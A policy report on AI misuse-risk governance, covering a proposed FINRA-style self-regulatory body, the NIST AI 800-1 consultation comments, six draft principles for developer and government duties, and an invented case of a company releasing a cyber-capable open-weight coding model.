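### An industry regulator

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force, through Clayton, could let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. An earlier White House draft with a similar aim stalled.

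Clayton knows the idea from finance because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. This arrangement gives industry experts a large role while a public agency keeps control.

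Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that AI self-regulation can be effective. But he says that safety, security and public trust will also need the government and others to take part.

AI would be a harder case than finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. A body for frontier AI might have six, all direct rivals judging one another. They could go easy on each other, or agree on standards that a newcomer can't meet. Independent directors, published decisions and a government agency that can reject the body's rules would all help. Brokers obey FINRA mainly because they can't legally do business with the public without joining. Congress would have to pass a law to give an AI body the same power over companies that decline to join.

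## Drafting principles both sides can accept

Officials and developers first need a text that both can accept, whoever enforces the rules. They can easily mistake shared wording for agreement. Drafters can check for this by comparing what each side has written about the same document. The consultation on NIST AI 800-1, the US draft guidance on managing misuse risk, allows this comparison because the government published a draft, companies and researchers criticised it in public, and the government published a revision.

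### The consultation on NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It was voluntary and had seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training a model to reporting publicly on how the developer manages it. The developer would decide in advance how much risk was unacceptable for each way someone might misuse a model. It would adjust or halt development until the risk of the model being stolen was within its limits, and release the model only if the risk of misuse was also within them.

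Abbate and Lekas set out the objections of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body. They called the draft an important first step, but objected that the institute recommended practices that depended on measuring risk while admitting that nobody could yet measure much of it. SIIA wanted the institute to label such practices "aspirational". It also thought the draft treated very different models alike and paid too little attention to the businesses that deploy them. It warned that publishing details of a model's safeguards could help attackers, and that lawmakers might turn the voluntary advice into regulation before anyone could follow it.

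Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had similar doubts about measurement but proposed a different remedy. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response with the same title as the draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a company releases a model. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a developer decides in advance which abilities require which safeguards and then tests for those abilities. Seven months earlier, in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) had given the example of a developer that would release a model only if doing so raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. Nobody could measure so small a change, so a company could claim to have met the limit with little risk of being contradicted.

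Schuett and Williams's group also wanted developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. And they wanted companies to report some information directly to the government.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

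| Issue | SIIA | Schuett and colleagues | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks nobody can measure well | Label the practices "aspirational" | Rely on capability thresholds | Match safeguards to capabilities, and accept that some objectives may be out of reach for now |
| Differences between models | Look at the risk each model adds, and tailor the advice | Heavier duties above 10²⁶ operations | Look at the risk each model adds, and let practices vary with a developer's size |
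| Other parties | Include deployers and others | Include downstream developers and computing providers | Advice for eight groups, including government agencies |
| Disclosure | Avoid helping attackers | Fuller public reports, with some information for the government alone | Public reports, with the option of giving sensitive details only to security authorities |

The institute did not adopt safety cases or the compute threshold in its main text. It also softened some of the advice. In the first draft, a developer worried about a release would decide whether to modify, delay or cancel it. The equivalent passage in the second draft no longer includes cancelling.

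Groups with different aims were pleased. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that were in line with the advocacy group's earlier feedback. This is encouraging, but the two groups may have liked different parts of the document.

The guidance then stalled. Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, from which the guidance took its definition of a dual-use model. The comment period continued until 15 March 2025, and groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) still responded. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the project as still active in August 2025, but no final version seems to have appeared. The draft that NIST released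 for comment in November 2026 covers only how to measure uplift.

### Reading the comments for agreement

The comments show why shared wording is weak evidence of agreement. SIIA and Schuett's group both wanted the advice to fit the model, but SIIA feared that strict recommendations would hold back open-source developers, while Schuett's group thought developers should not publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. They would probably give different answers about the same powerful open-weight model.

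The two sides are closer on disclosure than they sound. SIIA was worried about what attackers could read, and attackers wouldn't see a confidential report to the government. One clause on confidential reporting could therefore satisfy both sides, provided the government can keep the reports secret.

Both sides agreed to include other parties but did not fully settle what each party should do. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. For example, both sides can want a cloud company to help prevent misuse but disagree about whether it or the developer should close a customer's account.

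Drafters should ask each side to apply the draft text to the same AI model and compare the answers. They should not treat silence as consent, or a trade association's view as a promise by its members.

### A form for each principle

"Developers should manage misuse risk responsibly" is a principle that nobody would refuse to sign, because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. A useful principle has six parts:

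1. the harm it should prevent;
2. the trigger, meaning the event or test result that brings it into effect;
3. what the developer must do;
4. what the government must do in return;
5. a limit that protects innovation;
6. a date for reviewing it.

Drafters most often neglect the government's part. The second draft of AI 800-1 has a paragraph on government agencies, but it lists only things they "can" do, such as sharing information about misuse. A developer can't plan a launch around something an agency may or may not do.

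Here is how six principles might look in this form. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Principle | Harm and trigger | Developer's duty | Government's duty | Limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named severe harms | Mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical systems; evidence that a model could help with either | Describe who might misuse the model and how | Share what it knows about attackers | No duties for harms off the list; review yearly |
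| Scale duties to capability | The same harms; a model passes a published ability test | Strengthen safeguards as abilities grow | Keep the test current and say early whether it covers a model | Short reports from small firms; review every six months |
| Test by a deadline | Release of a dangerous model that nobody has checked; a covered model nears release | Give testers full access | Finish in 30 days, with one extension of 30 | A late test cannot block release; review after ten tests |
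| Protect confidential information | Theft of trade secrets or unpatched flaws; a developer hands over a model | Supply what the test needs | Use it only for testing, and report flaws to the software's makers | No demand for training methods unless a test needs them; review yearly |
| Publish criteria as far as security allows | Dangerous models left out and harmless ones caught; officials set or change a criterion | Publish its own conditions for release | Publish the ability, the test conditions and retired tasks | New criteria apply after 60 days; review when tasks retire |
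| Hold government users to stated limits | Mass surveillance and unreliable weapons; an agency buys a model | State limits before the sale and stay out of operations | Keep to the limits and let a cleared inspector check | No penalty for declining a contract; review with each major new model |

### Who has endorsed what

Targeting named harms has the widest support. The September 2026 accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Anthropic endorsed California's law, which defines catastrophic risk. The disagreement is over which harms to include. Both drafts of AI 800-1 list sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent alongside weapons. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) proposed separating predictable risks from those that depend on context. Schuett and colleagues suggested adding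 specialised biological design tools, which may be dangerous without being general-purpose. Abusive images are a serious and common harm, but they need different safeguards and investigators from weapons, so a separate text would serve victims better than a longer list.

OpenAI, SIIA and Schuett's group have all backed in writing some form of scaled duties, but they disagree about what the duties should scale with. Schuett and colleagues used training compute as a stand-in for capability, though they called it imperfect. SIIA and the second draft of AI 800-1 looked at how much a model adds to the risk from what is already available. Drafters who use this comparison have to name the baseline.

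Developers are most divided over testing. OpenAI supports mandatory tests with a deadline, Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block a release, and the heads of Meta and xAI lobbied against even a voluntary review. The Institute for Security and Technology objects to the deadline. This report's draft follows OpenAI's position, so Anthropic might sign it as a first step, but Meta would be harder to persuade.

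Nobody openly opposes confidentiality. The June order provides for it, and SIIA asked for care with information about safeguards. The objections concern who decides what is secret, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants a regulator to see anything a developer leaves out of its public report. That requirement should be a small burden on an honest developer.

The Federation of American Scientists and other critics want the criteria published, but the White House, which would have to act, has so far not accepted the principle. Drafters could point out that the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to publish their test methods in as much detail as public safety allowed. An agency could reasonably follow the same advice.

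The last principle's most powerful opponent is the Pentagon, which rejects any veto by a supplier. Anthropic insisted on written limits, and OpenAI and reportedly Google have accepted weaker ones. A drafter could begin with the Pentagon's own statements on mass surveillance and human judgment, since officials would find it awkward to reject their own words. The Pentagon would still want to be able to change its policy later, which is why the review date matters here.

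### An invented case

Suppose a company called Tarn has annual revenue of $80 million and has trained a coding model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws. In Tarn's own tests, it took over a standard test network in 8 of 20 attempts, while the best publicly downloadable model succeeded in 3. Tarn wants to publish the weights in six weeks because its customers, mostly hospitals and manufacturers, run models on their own machines.

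Little in current American law would delay it. The model is below California's and New York's compute thresholds, and the White House's voluntary framework reportedly exempts open models. The model is above the EU's threshold, so the AI Act would apply if Tarn offered it there.

The draft principles list attacks on critical systems as a harm, so Tarn has to describe who might use the model for one. The second draft of AI 800-1 notes that one ability can call for several descriptions, because a criminal gang and a foreign state would use it differently. A foreign intelligence service already employs people who find flaws, so the model might add little to what it can do. A gang without such people would gain much more. The government may know whether gangs are attempting such attacks, and would have to share what it can with Tarn.

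Because the ability test is public, Tarn can run it on an early version of the model and see that the rules will probably apply. Tarn files a short report because it is a small firm, but its model gets the same test as a large developer's.

CAISSI then has 30 days for the test. It first has to find out whether the gap between 8 successes and 3 reflects a real difference between the models. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. If each model made 100 attempts and the success rates stayed the same, that figure would fall below 0.1%. The two sides should agree on the number of attempts beforehand, so that neither can end the test when the results favor it.

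Tarn gives the testers its model's weights but not its training methods. If the model finds unknown flaws in real software during the test, the government has to report them to the software's makers by a fixed date. The NSA may dislike that promise, but without it Tarn would be helping to build the government's stock of cyber weapons.

The limits on government users have little effect in this case. Once the weights are public, an agency can download the model like anyone else, and Tarn can't see how the agency uses it. Tarn could put limits in its licence, but only an inspector with a security clearance could check whether a secret programme complied with them.

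Suppose the test confirms that the model is much better than anything people can download. CAISI recommends that Tarn first offer it to vetted defenders from its own servers for 90 days. This follows the second draft of AI 800-1, which suggests that developers consider offering a model through their own service to learn about its effects before they publish the weights. Including the test, Tarn would wait 120 days instead of the planned six weeks.

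Tarn objects that it could lose its whole lead. If closed models reached this level three months ago, and open models trail them by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated for cyber skills, a rival could publish an equally good model in one to four months. The draft can partly meet this objection by ending the hosted period as soon as someone else publishes such a model. The two sides would still disagree about whether 90 days is reasonable if nobody does. Even Schuett and colleagues' rule against publishing the most capable models would not settle this, because better closed models already exist. The rule would only require Tarn to assess the risks more thoroughly.

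The government decides whether the rules cover the model, and Tarn can appeal to independent assessors. Tarn decides whether to publish the weights, but must respond publicly to CAISSI's findings. If the test is late, Tarn may offer the hosted version after 30 days, but must withhold the weights until the extension ends.

In practice the Commerce Department might make the final decision, because it could use export controls to stop Tarn before publication, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The agreement should specify when the department may do this, require written reasons and set an end date for any order. If the department won't accept those terms, Tarn should know before it hands over the model that its right to decide is uncertain.

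### Signs that an agreement is failing

Vague shared wording is the earliest sign that the parties still disagree. Under the first draft of AI 800-1, developers would release a model only when they had "adequately managed" the risk. Tarn could say it had done so by warning its customers, while an official might think that no open release could qualify. If the parties would judge a case like Tarn's differently, they have postponed their disagreement until a real model arrives, when a launch date and a lot of money will depend on the answer.

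An agreement is also likely to fail if only one side has duties. The September 2026 accord makes companies responsible for all four layers of control, and the federal task force has demanded immediate incident reports without publishing what agencies will do with them. If companies don't get something in return, such as warnings about attackers or protection for honest reports, they will tend to disclose as little as they can. Likewise, a government that shares intelligence with developers but cannot check their safeguards will soon stop sharing it.

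Each deadline should have an automatic consequence, because missed deadlines matter most when nothing happens afterwards. For example, if a government test is late, a hosted release can go ahead, and if a developer reports an incident late, it loses its protection from penalties. NIST faced no rule requiring it to finish AI 800-1 or explain the delay, and there seems to be no final text more than 20 months after comments closed.

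Scope can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 180 published models already met the easily checked parts of the official definition, such as having tens of billions of parameters, although they thought few if any posed serious risks. Officials can also widen the scope, as the task force did by including every "jailbreak" in its plans for early warnings. The government could publish the number of covered models every three months so that developers notice when it rises. If the parties miss a review date, existing duties should stay in force, but officials should not be able to add harms or types of model until the review takes place.
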